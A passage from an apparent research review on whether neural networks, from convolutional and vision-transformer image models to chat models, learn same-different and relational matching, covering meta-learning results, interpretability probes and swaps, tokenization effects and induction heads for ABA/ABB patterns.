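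Held-out items could not have exposed this, because any cue that works for the training objects also works for new objects of the same kind. Two of the out-of-distribution tests missed it too, since coloured shapes and photographs both have textures. A useful test needs items for which the suspected cue leads to no answer or the wrong one, such as the squiggles and mismatched pairs used here.

### Unlucky runs and mirror images

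Four of the five CLIP transformers trained on squiggles generalized almost perfectly, but the fifth, which is included in the 97.8% average, did substantially worse on all three other kinds. All five began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of their training images. So the same network and data can lead to a general solution or a narrower one, and a single run is weak evidence of which is typical.

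Even the good runs learned a looser standard of sameness than pixel identity. On Puebla and Bowers' nine kinds of image, the CLIP transformer was perfect or nearly perfect on all but the arrows and the "lines", and it called every pair of "lines" the same. Tartaglini and colleagues suspected that the model treated mirror images as identical, and tested this with "different" pairs in which one object was a reflected copy of the other. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 77.1% on squiggles and from 97.7% to 51.6% on characters. Pretraining often includes horizontally flipped copies of images, which may teach a network to ignore reflection.

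They think the network answers "same" whenever its internal representations of two objects are similar enough. This would explain both its success with rotated objects on a table and its failure on Puebla and Bowers' rectangles, almost all of which it called "same". This notion of sameness is reasonable for photographs, since a mug remains the same mug when someone turns it round, but the rectangle test assumes a different one.

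### Training across many same-different tasks

CLIP networks are large and were trained on hundreds of millions of images, so their success leaves open whether the small networks of Kim and colleagues could ever learn the relation. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (Gupta, Rane and colleagues, 2025) used those small designs without pretraining. It treated each of ten kinds of image as a separate task, counting the SVRT drawings as one kind and taking the other nine from Puebla and Bowers.

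They changed the training method to meta-learning, which looks for starting weights from which a network can learn each task quickly. Training consists of episodes, each with images of a single kind. A copy of the network practises on 4, 6, 8 or 10 labelled images and then answers for three others. For starting weights θ, the practice step is

φ = θ − α × (gradient of the error on the practice images)

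where φ stands for the copy's adjusted weights and α, here 0.01, sets the size of the step. The training algorithm then changes θ so that φ makes fewer errors on the three other images. A feature that helps only with the practice images doesn't improve this score, so the method favours features that carry over from one set of images to another.

There were 1,000 episodes for each of the ten kinds of image, roughly 100,000 images in all. Gupta and colleagues also trained the same networks in the ordinary way on the same images. Their accuracy stayed close to 50% on new images of most kinds, although a two-layer network got 99% on the scrambled polygons. With meta-learning, the two-layer network was at chance on most kinds, but the six-layer network was almost perfect on all ten.

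For the out-of-distribution test, they meta-trained a six-layer network on nine kinds and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each kind. It scored about 95% or better on seven of the ten. It scored lower on the arrows, the "lines" and the scrambled polygons, but stayed above chance even on the "lines", where it did worst.

This contradicts the strongest versions of the earlier conclusion. A six-layer convolutional network, the size that Kim and colleagues had found inadequate, can judge sameness for several unfamiliar kinds of shape without separate channels or symbolic machinery. The difficulty lay at least partly in how researchers trained the networks. Puebla and Bowers' claim that current convolutional networks could not learn such judgments no longer holds for most of their own images.

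The test was easier than Puebla and Bowers' in one respect. If the test episodes had the same format as the training episodes, the network practised on up to ten labelled images of the new kind before answering, whereas their networks got none. People and animals usually get a few examples too, so this is a fair way to test learning, but it doesn't show that a network would recognize sameness in a new kind of image without examples. All ten kinds were simple drawings, so the results don't show whether the meta-trained network would work on photographs, or what it would compare if colour and shape pointed to different answers.

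### A match that the model fails to report

A low score can also mislead, because a network may encode a match and still give the wrong answer. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-VL-8B, which answers questions about images in text, could find the exact copy of a reference squiggle among lettered options. The model chose correctly 41% of the time. Comparing its image-processing activity for the reference and each option identified the copy every time, but this is weak evidence by itself because identical pixels naturally produce matching activity. A fairer probe, with access to the same input as the model's own answer, reached 64%, still well above the model's 41%.

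The gap was almost the same for familiar shapes, so the squiggles' lack of names doesn't explain it. The model could name the familiar reference shapes, and it always found the right letter when the question gave the name. Combining these two steps would have given it the right answer to about 82% of the full questions, but it got 63% right.

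## Inside vision transformers trained on relational matching

A CLIP transformer could judge sameness on unfamiliar kinds of image, but its accuracy scores did not show how it did so. Lepori and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that result, then trained vision transformers on two tasks and traced the steps between the image and the answer.

The first task is to judge whether two objects are the same or different. The second is hierarchical equality, in which each image contains two pairs and the answers are "same" and "different" instead of "true" and "false". One pair is always in the top left corner, and the other can be anywhere else.

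### Objects that fit the patches

The 256 objects combine 16 shapes with 16 colours, and two objects count as the same only if both shape and colour match. Each pixel varies randomly around its object's colour, and the variation changes from image to image, so two red stars never have identical pixels and comparing single pixels won't work.

A vision transformer computes a separate internal representation for each patch of an image. In the main experiments, patches are 16 × 16 pixels and each object lies within a block of exactly four patches, so the researchers can tell which representations belong to which object. Objects in photographs rarely line up with patches this way.

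Each task had 6,400 training images, half of them "same". Most of the networks were pretrained. Besides CLIP and ImageNet pretraining, the study used DINO and DINOv2, which learn without labels to represent altered versions of the same picture similarly, and a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture. The table gives percentage accuracy, with chance at 50%. The last column is for networks trained on only two colours per shape and tested on the other combinations.

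| Pretraining | Images (millions) | One pair | One pair, realistic scenes | Two pairs | Two pairs, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | 99.3 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| DINOv2 | 142 | 99.5 | 48.0 | 98.2 | 94.7 |
| ImageNet labels | 14.2 | 97.5 | 53.0 | 89.3 | 84.0 |
| DINO | 1.28 | 95.6 | 50.9 | 87.7 | 85.2 |
| MAE | 1.28 | 98.0 | 52.4 | 93.4 | 85.3 |
| None | – | 80.5 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 50.0 |

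The one-pair and two-pair scores come from new images of familiar objects, so they don't measure performance on held-out items. A CLIP network with larger patches was tested on shapes and colours absent from training and scored 95.8% on one pair and 90.5% on two. The realistic scenes, which resemble the tabletop scenes of Tartaglini and colleagues, are a harder out-of-distribution test, and only CLIP beat chance on them.

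Lepori and colleagues suspect that the number of pretraining images matters more than the pretraining method. The results for CLIP and DINOv2 fit this explanation, but MAE, which was pretrained on less than a tenth as many images as the ImageNet network, beat it on two pairs.

### Within objects, then between them

To find out when a network starts comparing objects, the researchers measured how much of each attention head's attention leaves an object. For each object in an image, they calculated the share of attention from its patches that goes to patches outside it, including the background. They took the larger of the two objects' shares as the head's score for that image, then averaged the scores over 500 "same" and 500 "different" images. Heads with an average near 0 are "local", and those near 1 are "global".

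The CLIP network has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. Local heads dominate the first half and global heads the second. When the network compares two pairs of objects, attention within objects peaks at layer 3, attention between the two objects of a pair peaks at layer 5, and attention between the pairs peaks after that. A person might work through the problem in the same order. From layer 7 on, nearly all the attention that leaves an object goes to the background. The network may be storing intermediate results in these empty patches.

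Lepori and colleagues call the first half the perceptual stage and the second half the relational stage. DINOv2 also goes through the stages in order, but less cleanly, and its attention between pairs peaks only in the last layer. The ImageNet network follows the order loosely. DINO and MAE mix local and global heads throughout, and a network trained from scratch on one pair has almost no local heads.

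The two-stage order is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good score. MAE reached 93.4% on two pairs without it, while DINOv2 showed both stages on the realistic scenes and still scored 48%. Attention patterns also show only where information could flow, so the researchers then changed the models' internal activity directly.

### Swapping a colour or a shape

Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) was used to test whether a vision transformer stores shape and colour separately. DAS looks for a rotation of a network's activity that isolates one variable. Suppose the base image shows an orange cross and a brown cross, so the answer is "different". The source image contains a brown object, and its answer is also "different". Copying only the colour from the brown object into the orange cross should change the base image's answer to "same". Copying the source image's answer couldn't do that,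 because both answers are already "different".

While fitting the rotation, the researchers also shuffled the source object's four patches. The colour from its bottom left patch might go into the top right patch of the cross, so the swap could work only if every patch carried the colour of the whole object.

Swaps of colour and shape succeeded in the early layers of the CLIP network on both tasks, but did no better than chance from layer 5 on. As a control, the researchers copied from the wrong object in the source image, which changed the answers no more often than chance. DINOv2 gave similar results, and the other networks separated colour and shape less well.

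Storing colour and shape separately ought to help with new combinations, since a network that has learned to compare colours needn't relearn how to do so for every shape. Across the six kinds of network, those with more successful swaps scored higher on unseen combinations and on new shapes and colours. But CLIP and DINOv2 also had by far the most pretraining, so we can't tell from six networks whether the separation caused the better scores.

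### Can a swap work for the wrong reason?

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a DAS swap can change an answer through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, x and y. x depends on the object's colour, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use y, but it is 0 for every image. The base image gives (−1, 0) and the source image gives (1, 0). If DAS picks the diagonal direction, halfway between the x and y axes, the swap changes the base to (0, 1). Now y is 1 and the answer changes, although the network never used either number to handle colour.

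Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that good explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how the critics trained and evaluated their swaps. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that the two sides disagree about how common the problem is. It addresses the dispute by scoring methods for detecting harmful swaps on test cases where those swaps are known in advance.

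The criticism applies only weakly to the swaps of colour and shape. Lepori and colleagues applied DAS to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Makelov and colleagues consider swaps there less prone to the illusion. The search also used only rotations and a choice of coordinates, so Sutter and colleagues' theorem about unrestricted transformations doesn't apply.

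### Comparing colours that no image contains

A network could pass all these tests with a comparison that works only for the 16 colours it was trained on. To check for this, Lepori and colleagues kept the rotation fixed and put new vectors in the place where the network stores colour or shape. Starting from two objects that differ only in colour, they gave both the same new colour vector. If the network compares whatever vectors are stored there, its output should change to "same". They also ran the reverse test, giving two identical objects different new vectors.

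They made the new vectors in four ways:

- adding the vectors of two familiar objects
- averaging the vectors of two familiar objects
- drawing each number separately from the range that familiar objects produce
- drawing each number from a standard normal distribution, regardless of what familiar objects produce

In the CLIP network, added vectors worked well, averaged ones worked partly, separately drawn ones worked a little, and fully random ones failed. The best results came from layers 2 and 3, near the end of the perceptual stage. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the learned comparison is "somewhat abstract", since it doesn't depend on memorizing particular objects but fails on arbitrary vectors.

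Added vectors did better than averaged ones, which is odd because the average of two vectors points in the same direction as their sum and is half as long. This may be because the network outputs "same" whenever two vectors are close enough, as Tartaglini and colleagues suspected their networks did. If the colour vectors vary independently, two sums will typically be 1.4 times as far apart as two real colours, while two averages will be only 0.7 times as far apart. The network would then be more likely to output "same" for two different averages.

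The failure with random vectors is harder to interpret. An ideal rule for sameness would apply to any vectors, and the small equality networks of Geiger and colleagues did handle new random vectors, but they had trained on vectors of that sort. The CLIP network had not, and perhaps no image would ever produce such a vector. A network could therefore fail this test and still do well on new colours in real images, as the larger-patch CLIP network did. When each object covered four patches, the random method also put the same vector into all four, while adding and averaging kept the differences between patches.

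Even an ordinary swap can produce activity that no input would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives the example of a network whose natural activity fills a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on the circle's edge, but combining the first number of one with the second number of the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.4 from the centre and outside the circle. The study found this kind of drift in several common methods, including DAS. The drift can be harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also set off computations that normally stay inactive. Novel vectors carry a greater risk of this because they are unusual by design, so both successes and failures in this test are weaker evidence than results from swaps between real images.

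### One direction for "same"

Hierarchical equality allows a more direct test of the relational stage, in which the network would judge each pair on the way to its answer. Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether a pair's two objects match from the network's activity for that pair. In the CLIP network, the probe reached its best accuracy at layer 5 and kept that accuracy in later layers.

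The probe also supplies one direction for "same" and one for "different". When the researchers added the "different" direction to the activity of a matching pair at layer 5, the network's answer reliably changed as if the pair no longer matched. Adding the direction that a pair already had made little difference. In deeper layers, adding the "different" direction stopped working, presumably because the network had already used the judgment, although the probe could still read it.

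These directions can't simply represent the network's final answer, because adding the same vector has to change that answer in opposite ways depending on the other pair. Turning a matching pair into "different" should change the answer from "same" to "different" if the other pair matches, and from "different" to "same" if it doesn't.

This is good evidence that the CLIP network solves the task by coding each pair and comparing the codes. The code doesn't depend on the objects' appearance, at least among the familiar shapes and colours in the test images. DINOv2 gave the same result. The change worked much less well in the ImageNet, DINO and MAE networks, and halving or doubling the length of the added vector didn't help in the ImageNet and DINO networks. MAE must therefore reach its 93.4% by some other method, perhaps by using several codes for "same" that depend on what the objects look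 like.

### Supplying the missing stages

Networks without pretraining stayed at chance on the harder task, which compares two pairs of objects. To find out what they lacked, Lepori and colleagues added one or both of two aids to their training. The first rewards the network for storing shape and colour separately at layer 3, with shape readable from one half of each patch's activity and colour from the other. The second rewards some attention heads for attending in the right order: within objects in layers 3 to 5, between the objects of a pair in layers 6 and 7, and, for the harder task, between pairs in layers 8 and 9.

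The table gives percentage accuracy for networks that trained on 32 of the 256 combinations.

| Task | Aid | New images | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | None | 76.5 | 76.0 |
| One pair | Separate storage | 94.6 | 86.1 |
| One pair | Attention order | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| Two pairs | None | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| Two pairs | Separate storage | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Two pairs | Attention order | 50.1 | 50.1 |
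| Two pairs | Both | 94.1 | 77.4 |

Either aid alone was enough for the network to handle one pair, but it needed both to handle two pairs. With only the attention aid, it reached 66.1% on its training images but did not generalize at all to new ones.

The researchers also removed parts of the combined treatment, which scored 91.4% on new images when complete. Accuracy fell to 49.9% without the reward for attention within a pair, but only to 83.2% without the reward for attention between pairs and 87.7% without the reward for attention within objects. Comparing the two objects of a pair seems to be the step that the network can't learn unaided. Geiger and colleagues supplied that step when they trained a network on simple equality first.

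The aids show that a network can fail if either stage is missing. They don't show that CLIP's network learned the stages for the same reason, since its pretraining didn't reward them. The repaired network also did much worse on new combinations than the CLIP network, which scored 98.3%, so the aids replaced only part of what pretraining provides.

### How patches become objects

The 2024 study fine-tuned its networks on the tasks it then examined, so it is unclear how much of the perceptual stage existed before fine-tuning. Later studies of pretrained networks without this fine-tuning test binding (whether a network represents certain patches as belonging to one object), but not same-different judgment.

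Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe on photographs to tell whether two patches belong to the same object. The probe scored 90.2% on DINOv2, 82.9% on CLIP and 76.3% on MAE, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". The models therefore carry some information about which patches belong together before fine-tuning, and the weak signal in MAE is consistent with its missing perceptual stage. But DINOv2 has a stronger signal than CLIP and still failed on the realistic same-different scenes, so poor binding probably isn't why it failed.

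One cue for binding is an unbroken outline. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) showed networks two identical blobs and trained probes to tell which patches belonged together. Rotating the patches or shuffling their positions, which breaks the outline but keeps the patches' contents, made the probes less accurate. Accuracy stayed far above chance, so the networks use other cues as well. Some heads, mostly in the first four layers, attend more strongly between neighbouring patches when a curve continues from one to the next. Switching off the five heads most sensitive to this continuity often reduced the probes' accuracy more on whole blobs than on scrambled ones.

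These results suggest that the 2024 study made binding unusually easy by using small, plain objects of exactly four patches. Singal (2026) found in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* that the same-object signal weakens as two patches get further apart, then levels off, and that it is weaker for large objects. A network that handles four-patch shapes well might still fail to bind the patches of an object that fills half the image.

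*Objects as Addresses* (2026) complicates the division into early local heads and late global ones. It tested whether eight pretrained networks could distinguish two objects of the same category, such as two zebras. Certain heads distinguished them better than the network's general activity did, and in DINOv2 and MAE the strongest of these heads were in the last layers. In these heads, patches from the same animal tend to attend to a common region, which differs from one animal to another. When the researchers pasted in identical copies of one zebra, each copy had its own region, which moved when the copy moved. The region needn't be at the object's centre, and if much of it lies outside the object, the scoring method of Lepori and colleagues would count the head as global even though it helps keep one object separate from another. Some of the attention in their relational stage may therefore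 still be perceptual.

Models that also process language can add further steps. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how Qwen2-VL-7B, which takes images and text, describes the one object missing from a caption. Its middle layers represented the object's position, and later layers retrieved its colour and shape. When the researchers swapped the position codes of two objects, the model reported the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases. The position code works for any object, much as the "same" direction works for any familiar pair. Minegishi and colleagues found a closer parallel to the two stages in models of this type, where early layers group pictures by their objects and late layers group them by relation.

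## Letter pairs given to chat models

Researchers trained the image networks on sameness before testing them on it. A chat model, which is a language model trained further to hold conversations, can attempt relational match-to-sample (RMTS) from a written prompt alone, and with letters it doesn't have to find objects in a picture. Monk, Meyer and Ngo tried this in *Language Models Do Not Possess the Uniquely Human Cognitive Ability of Relational Abstraction* (January 2024), and all the models they tested failed. The failure was probably real for those models and that prompt, but it can't support a conclusion about language models in general.

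### The guessing game

The prompt presents the task as a game in which the model sees a sample pair and two other pairs, and has to guess which of the other two is correct. The instructions never mention sameness. The prompt then shows two solved rounds, with answers in the form "My guess is: CC", each followed by "Correct!". The model plays more rounds with new letters and is told after each answer whether it was right. Animals in RMTS experiments similarly have to discover what earns the reward.

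These are the rounds that Monk and colleagues print from the prompt:

| Where it appears | Sample | Options | Relational match | Its position | Wrong option reuses a sample letter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | FF | QQ, FH | QQ | First | Yes |
| First solved round | AA | AB, CC | CC | Second | Yes |
| Second solved round | FJ | AB, CC | AB | First | No |
| First round for the model | QQ | WJ, KK | KK | Second | No |

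The two solved rounds have the same options and differ only in the sample, so a preference for CC can't explain both answers. But both answers fit a rule based on position, which is to choose the second option if the sample is a double and the first if it isn't. That rule also gives the right answer in the model's own first round, so the model needs later rounds with other arrangements to learn that the rule is wrong.

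GPT-4 and five small open models (Mistral, Llama 2, Vicuna, Solar and Orca 2) played the game through a programming interface. The preprint lists the open models as 7-billion-parameter versions. The researchers ran ten tests of 25 rounds each. They kept a running score, adding 1 for each correct answer and subtracting 1 for each wrong one, and plotted the ten scores with their average.

They then replaced the letters with words and lengthened the game to 100 rounds, in case a model was learning slowly, as an animal might through conditioning. They tested only Solar and Mistral on this version, and both stayed at chance.

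### What 25 rounds can detect

If a model answers each round correctly with probability p, its score after 25 rounds has

expected value = 25 × (2p − 1)

standard deviation = 10 × √(p(1 − p))

A guesser therefore averages 0 with a standard deviation of 5. A single game is weak evidence, since a guesser scores +5 or higher about one time in five. The average of ten games has a standard deviation of 5/√10, or about 1.6, so by the usual 5% standard, an average more than about 3.1 from 0 would count as different from chance.

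| True accuracy | Expected score | Probability that the ten-game average differs detectably from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5% |
| 55% | +2.5 | 35% |
| 60% | +5 | 89% |
| 65% | +7.5 | More than 99% |
| 75% | +12.5 | Almost 100% |

With 250 rounds per model, the test would usually have failed to distinguish a model that was right 55% of the time from one that was guessing. Detecting the difference 80% of the time would have taken nearly 800 rounds per model. But the test would almost certainly have detected an ability like that of Christie and Gentner's four-year-olds, who scored 65%, so low statistical power isn't a good reason to dismiss the result.

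The calculation assumes that the ten games were independent, but Monk and colleagues don't report whether each game used new letters or what temperature they used, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. With the temperature at zero and the same letters every time, the ten games would be nearly identical. The average would then have a standard deviation near 5, and even 60% accuracy would be hard to tell from guessing.

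### Why the score was low

Monk and colleagues show curves but no table of accuracies, so it is hard to tell what the models were doing wrong. If samples and positions were balanced, a model that habitually picked the doubled pair or the first option would score about the same as one that guessed, but the preprint doesn't report whether they were balanced.

In the first solved round, the wrong option, AB, shares a letter with the sample, AA. If every "same" sample came with an option like that and no "different" sample did, a model that relied on surface matching, choosing the option that shared a letter with the sample, would get none of the "same" rounds right and half of the others. Its accuracy would be 25% and its expected score −12.5. A steadily falling score therefore suggests matching by letters, while one that fluctuates around zero suggests guessing or a fixed habit.

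Monk and colleagues did not test people on the game either. They rely on earlier studies for the claim that humans pass easily and animals consistently fail. The claim about animals was already wrong in 2024, because crows, parrots and Fagot and Thompson's baboons had passed. Adults do pass the usual versions of the task easily, but this version hides the rule and makes a wrong one easy to find.

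Kroupin and Carey (2022) ran five experiments with human adults in *The Importance of Inference in Relational Reasoning*. The results were consistent with the possibility that some differences between populations on RMTS come only from inductive biases, meaning which rule a subject tends to try first. A chat model might likewise start with a rule about position or particular letters and spend much of a 25-round game on it. Giving the same prompt to a group of people would show how often they do this too.

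### Stating the rule and breaking it

In a short follow-up, Monk and colleagues told the models the rule, but still none of them did well. They also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by hand in ChatGPT, and both models restated the rule correctly at each step and then chose the wrong pair.

This is their most interesting finding, because failure to infer the rule can't explain the errors of a model that has just written it out. They also measured it least, reporting no scores for the follow-up and linking to only one ChatGPT conversation with each model.

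To apply the rule, the model has to classify the sample and both options, then compare the results. It can write "if the sample is the same, choose the same pair" without doing any of this for the letters it was given. Chain of thought could give it room for those steps, but in the main test, models were asked only for a guess in a fixed form. Monk and colleagues name chain of thought as a next step. In the image version that Minegishi and colleagues later ran, it raised the two weakest of their five commercial models by more than 50 points each.

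GPT-4 was much better at following its own rules in a study by Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*. It had to learn an invented adjective such as "wudsy" from lists of objects like "medium blue rectangle". After each list, it received the correct labels, much as the letter-pair players received feedback. Some of the 112 hidden rules concerned an object's own features, such as "blue or small", and others depended on relations between objects, such as "same shape as a yellow object".

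| Accuracy on the last quarter of objects | Rules about an object's own features | Rules about relations between objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |

The right-hand column makes the models look more capable than they are. GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, scored 70.9% on the relational rules after a shorter series of lists, so a model can score in the seventies with little grasp of the relation.

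Loo and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to state its rule before labelling each new list. Its labels matched its stated rule for about 96% of objects, on both kinds of rule. But none of its final rules mentioned a relation between objects. They mostly combined features of the objects it had seen labelled "true". In the ChatGPT conversations, by contrast, the model had the relational rule but failed to follow it.

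One likely reason for the difference is that the model can check some rules against the input more easily than others. It can read the word "blue" directly in the text, but it may not be able to read directly whether AA contains the same letter twice.

### Letters inside tokens

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and gives the language model a number for each one. If AA becomes one token and CC another, the model receives two numbers that don't show the doubled letters. It can recognize the doubling only if it has learned from its training text that each token spells a letter twice. Geiger and colleagues traced the failures of older networks to a similar problem with item codes.

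Tokenizers also split the same characters differently depending on the surrounding text. *Debugging code world models* (2026) gives the example of "-.", which is a single token on its own. The string "a-.-.b" contains "-." twice, but none of its tokens is "-.", and a model asked to split the string at "-." gets it wrong. In a letter-pair game, AB might be one token while a rarer pair such as WJ is two, and a model could respond to the number of tokens.

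*StringLLM* (2024) argues that language models are weak at tasks such as recognizing palindromes partly because tokenization doesn't split text into characters.

Monk and colleagues used words partly to rule out tokenization as the problem. With words, "same" means that a whole word appears twice, so the model doesn't need to know any spelling. Solar and Mistral stayed at chance on words, so tokenization is unlikely to be the whole reason for their failure. But GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, was not tested on words, and nobody has determined whether it fails to compare relations or to identify the letters.

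Tokenization may not be the cause of errors on letter pairs, though. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) tested models on counting the items in a list. Lists of random strings used about four times as many tokens per item as the comparison lists, yet every model counted them more accurately, by 7 to 24 percentage points. Random strings are more distinctive, which may have helped. The result is evidence against a general rule that more tokens make a task harder, but it doesn't show whether a model can tell that AA is a double, because counting items doesn't require knowing their letters. A direct test would give the same model the same pairs with and without a space between the letters.

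### Text tests before and after

There was evidence before the letter-pair study that a large language model could use sameness in text. *Is the Computation of Abstract Sameness Relations Human-Like in Neural Language Models?* (2022) describes a pilot in which GPT-3 saw a few examples of two syllables expanded into an ABA pattern, such as "an ba" into "an ba an", and then turned "da ru" into "da ru da". OpenAI's smaller models at the time did not produce the pattern. The pilot was informal, and ABA completion needs only one relation, with no second pair to compare it with. Still, GPT-3 applied the pattern to syllables that weren't in its examples. Yang and colleagues have since traced how a later model does this internally.

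Monk and colleagues did not compare models with people, but later studies have. In *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025) gave eight language models and a group of people abstract patterns to complete. People averaged 82.7%, and the three largest models scored between 75% and 81.8%.

Nobody appears to have repeated the letter-pair game with models from 2025 or 2026, so no result directly overturns the paper's finding, but the general claim in its title is false of current models. In the image study by Minegishi and colleagues, three of the five commercial models chose the relational match every time without chain of thought, even though the other option reused the sample's objects.

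The preprint also suggests memorization as an explanation for GPT-4's failures on logic puzzles. Given a changed version of the well-known river-crossing puzzle, GPT-4 began with the first step of the standard solution. Memorization is a plausible explanation for failures on famous puzzles, but it can't explain the failure on letter pairs, which have no standard solution to memorize.

### Relations stated in words

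The later study most similar to the letter-pair study is *Assessing the Relational Abilities of Large Language Models and Large Reasoning Models* (Raemaekers, Finn and De Houwer, 2025), from Ghent University. It used 1,364 logic problems about three-letter nonsense words, each in ten versions with different words, for 13,640 in all. A typical problem states that COR is the same as WUG and WUG is different from LOM, then asks whether COR is the same as LOM. Half the problems suggest a correct conclusion and half an incorrect one. The models had to reply with only "yes" or "no".

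Two of the models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B, were ordinary language models. The other two, GPT OSS 20B and GPT OSS 120B, were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. The table gives percentage accuracy, where chance is 50%.

| Relations | Llama 70B | Llama 405B | GPT OSS 20B | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same and different | 70.6 | 83.2 | 99.3 | 99.8 |
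| Same and opposite | 55.2 | 61.3 | 91.1 | 93.6 |
| More than and less than | 100 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Before and after | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Contains and is part of | 92.6 | 98.6 | 86.8 | 98.6 |
| I and you, here and there, now and then | 86.7 | 92.2 | 87.5 | 89.8 |
| Analogy | 47.3 | 55.2 | 83.3 | 83.9 |
| Meanings or values carried from word to word | 69.0 | 82.1 | 96.7 | 99.2 |

The first row tests deduction and is not a same-different task in the sense used for pigeons and image networks. The problem states that COR and WUG, two visibly different strings, are the same, so the model has to combine stated relations rather than detect one. All four models were almost perfect at such deduction when the relation was "more than" or "before".

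The analogy problems are closer to RMTS. For example, a model reads that A is the same as B and B is the same as C, and has to decide whether A is to B as B is to C. The premises state the relation within each pair, which a subject in RMTS has to work out, so the model only has to recognize that both relations are "the same as". Even so, the two Llama models scored at about chance.

The study gives Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on analogies as 55.31% in the text and 47.31% in the table. The table is probably right, because 246 correct answers out of 520 problems give 47.31%, while no whole number of correct answers gives 55.31%.

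On problems combining "same" with "different" or "opposite", the Llama models fell from perfect scores to chance as the number of premises rose from one to five, while the GPT models lost about ten points. Llama 3.1 405B also seemed biased towards answering "yes". On analogies built from these relations, its accuracy was around 80% when the suggested conclusion was correct and below 50% when it wasn't, so a test with only correct conclusions would have overstated its ability.

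Analogies built from "more than" and "less than" were the hardest. The Llama models scored below 25%, which is too low to be explained by guessing, and the GPT models scored about 50%. Raemaekers and colleagues suggest that the models' answers may have been reasonable, because if A is five more than B and B is twenty more than C, the two relations are arguably not the same. But a model that read the relations this strictly should also have answered wrongly when asked whether they were different, and accuracy tended to rise on problems with incorrect conclusions. A tendency to answer "no" on these analogies would fit that rise better.

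Raemaekers and colleagues repeated all the problems with the premises in random order. Accuracy on "same" and "different" changed by less than nine percentage points for every model, and Llama 3.1 405B improved from 83.2% to 89.3%. On analogies, GPT OSS 20B fell to 77.5% and GPT OSS 120B to 79.8%. So the models weren't relying heavily on each premise linking to the next. Because the problems use nonsense words, the models probably hadn't seen these exact problems in training, but they had almost certainly seen problems with the same structure.

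The reasoning models' large lead on analogies is weak evidence that chain of thought helps, because the two model families also differ in training data and design, and the study did not test any model both with and without written steps.

There is no proper human baseline here either. Raemaekers and colleagues claimed in their first draft that the models did as well as people or better, but withdrew the claim after a reviewer pointed this out. The nearest comparison is a 69-question test in which adults scored 80–90% on most of the basic relations and about 65% on analogies. The GPT models scored higher on analogies, at 83–84%, but the adults answered different questions.

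## Repetition rules (ABA and ABB) inside large language models

We can't tell from Monk and colleagues' letter-pair scores where in a model the comparison went wrong. Yang and colleagues took a relational task that a large language model does well and traced how the model does it. Each prompt follows ABA or ABB, the identity rules behind the sequences that Marcus's team played to infants. The prompt contains two complete examples made of random tokens, followed by the first two tokens of a third example, which the model has to finish. Llama 3.1 70B got 95% of these prompts right.

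Suppose a prompt has the lines "iac ^ ilege ^ iac", "ptest ^ yi ^ ptest" and "ks ^ ixe ^". The first two lines follow ABA, so the answer is "ks". If they had followed ABB, as in "iac ^ ilege ^ ilege", the answer would have been "ixe".

### What the random tokens rule out

A language model learns which tokens tend to follow which, so it could finish "tick, tock, tick" from memory. But "ks ^ ixe ^" has almost certainly never occurred in its training text, and nothing about the two tokens makes either a more likely continuation. The model can work out the answer only from the examples in the prompt. These share no tokens with the unfinished line (the query), so copying one of their tokens is always wrong. A model that always repeats the first token of the query gets the ABA prompts right and the ABB prompts wrong.

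Even when the tokens are random, the format "x, y, x" is probably very familiar to the model, because training text is full of tables, lists and code in which one column repeats another.

Completing a pattern also requires less than relational match-to-sample (RMTS). In RMTS, the subject has to determine whether two items match. In an ABA or ABB example, the last token always matches one of the two before it, and the model only has to find which. Attention heads are well suited to this because a head divides a fixed total of attention among the positions it can see, and the matching position can get the largest share. When nothing matches, the head still distributes the same total, which makes the absence of a match hard to detect. The ESBN had the same difficulty and needed a separate confidence value to tell AA from AB. The model also never has to judge whether two relations are the same.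 It only has to apply a relation such as "the last repeats the first" to the query and produce a token.

### One prompt, three kinds of head

Yang and colleagues propose that Llama solves the prompt in three steps, each with its own set of attention heads.

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, work at the last token of each example. At the second "iac" they compare the token with the ones before it and attend mostly to the first "iac". They bring back its place in the example instead of the token itself, and this gives the last token a role, A. In an ABB example they attend to the middle token, and the role is B.
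2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, work at the final "^", where the model has to answer. They attend to the last tokens of the two examples and pick up the roles stored there. Both are A, so the heads predict that the next role is A.
3. Retrieval heads, in the late layers, also work at the final "^". They look in the query for the token with role A, attend to "ks" and copy it.

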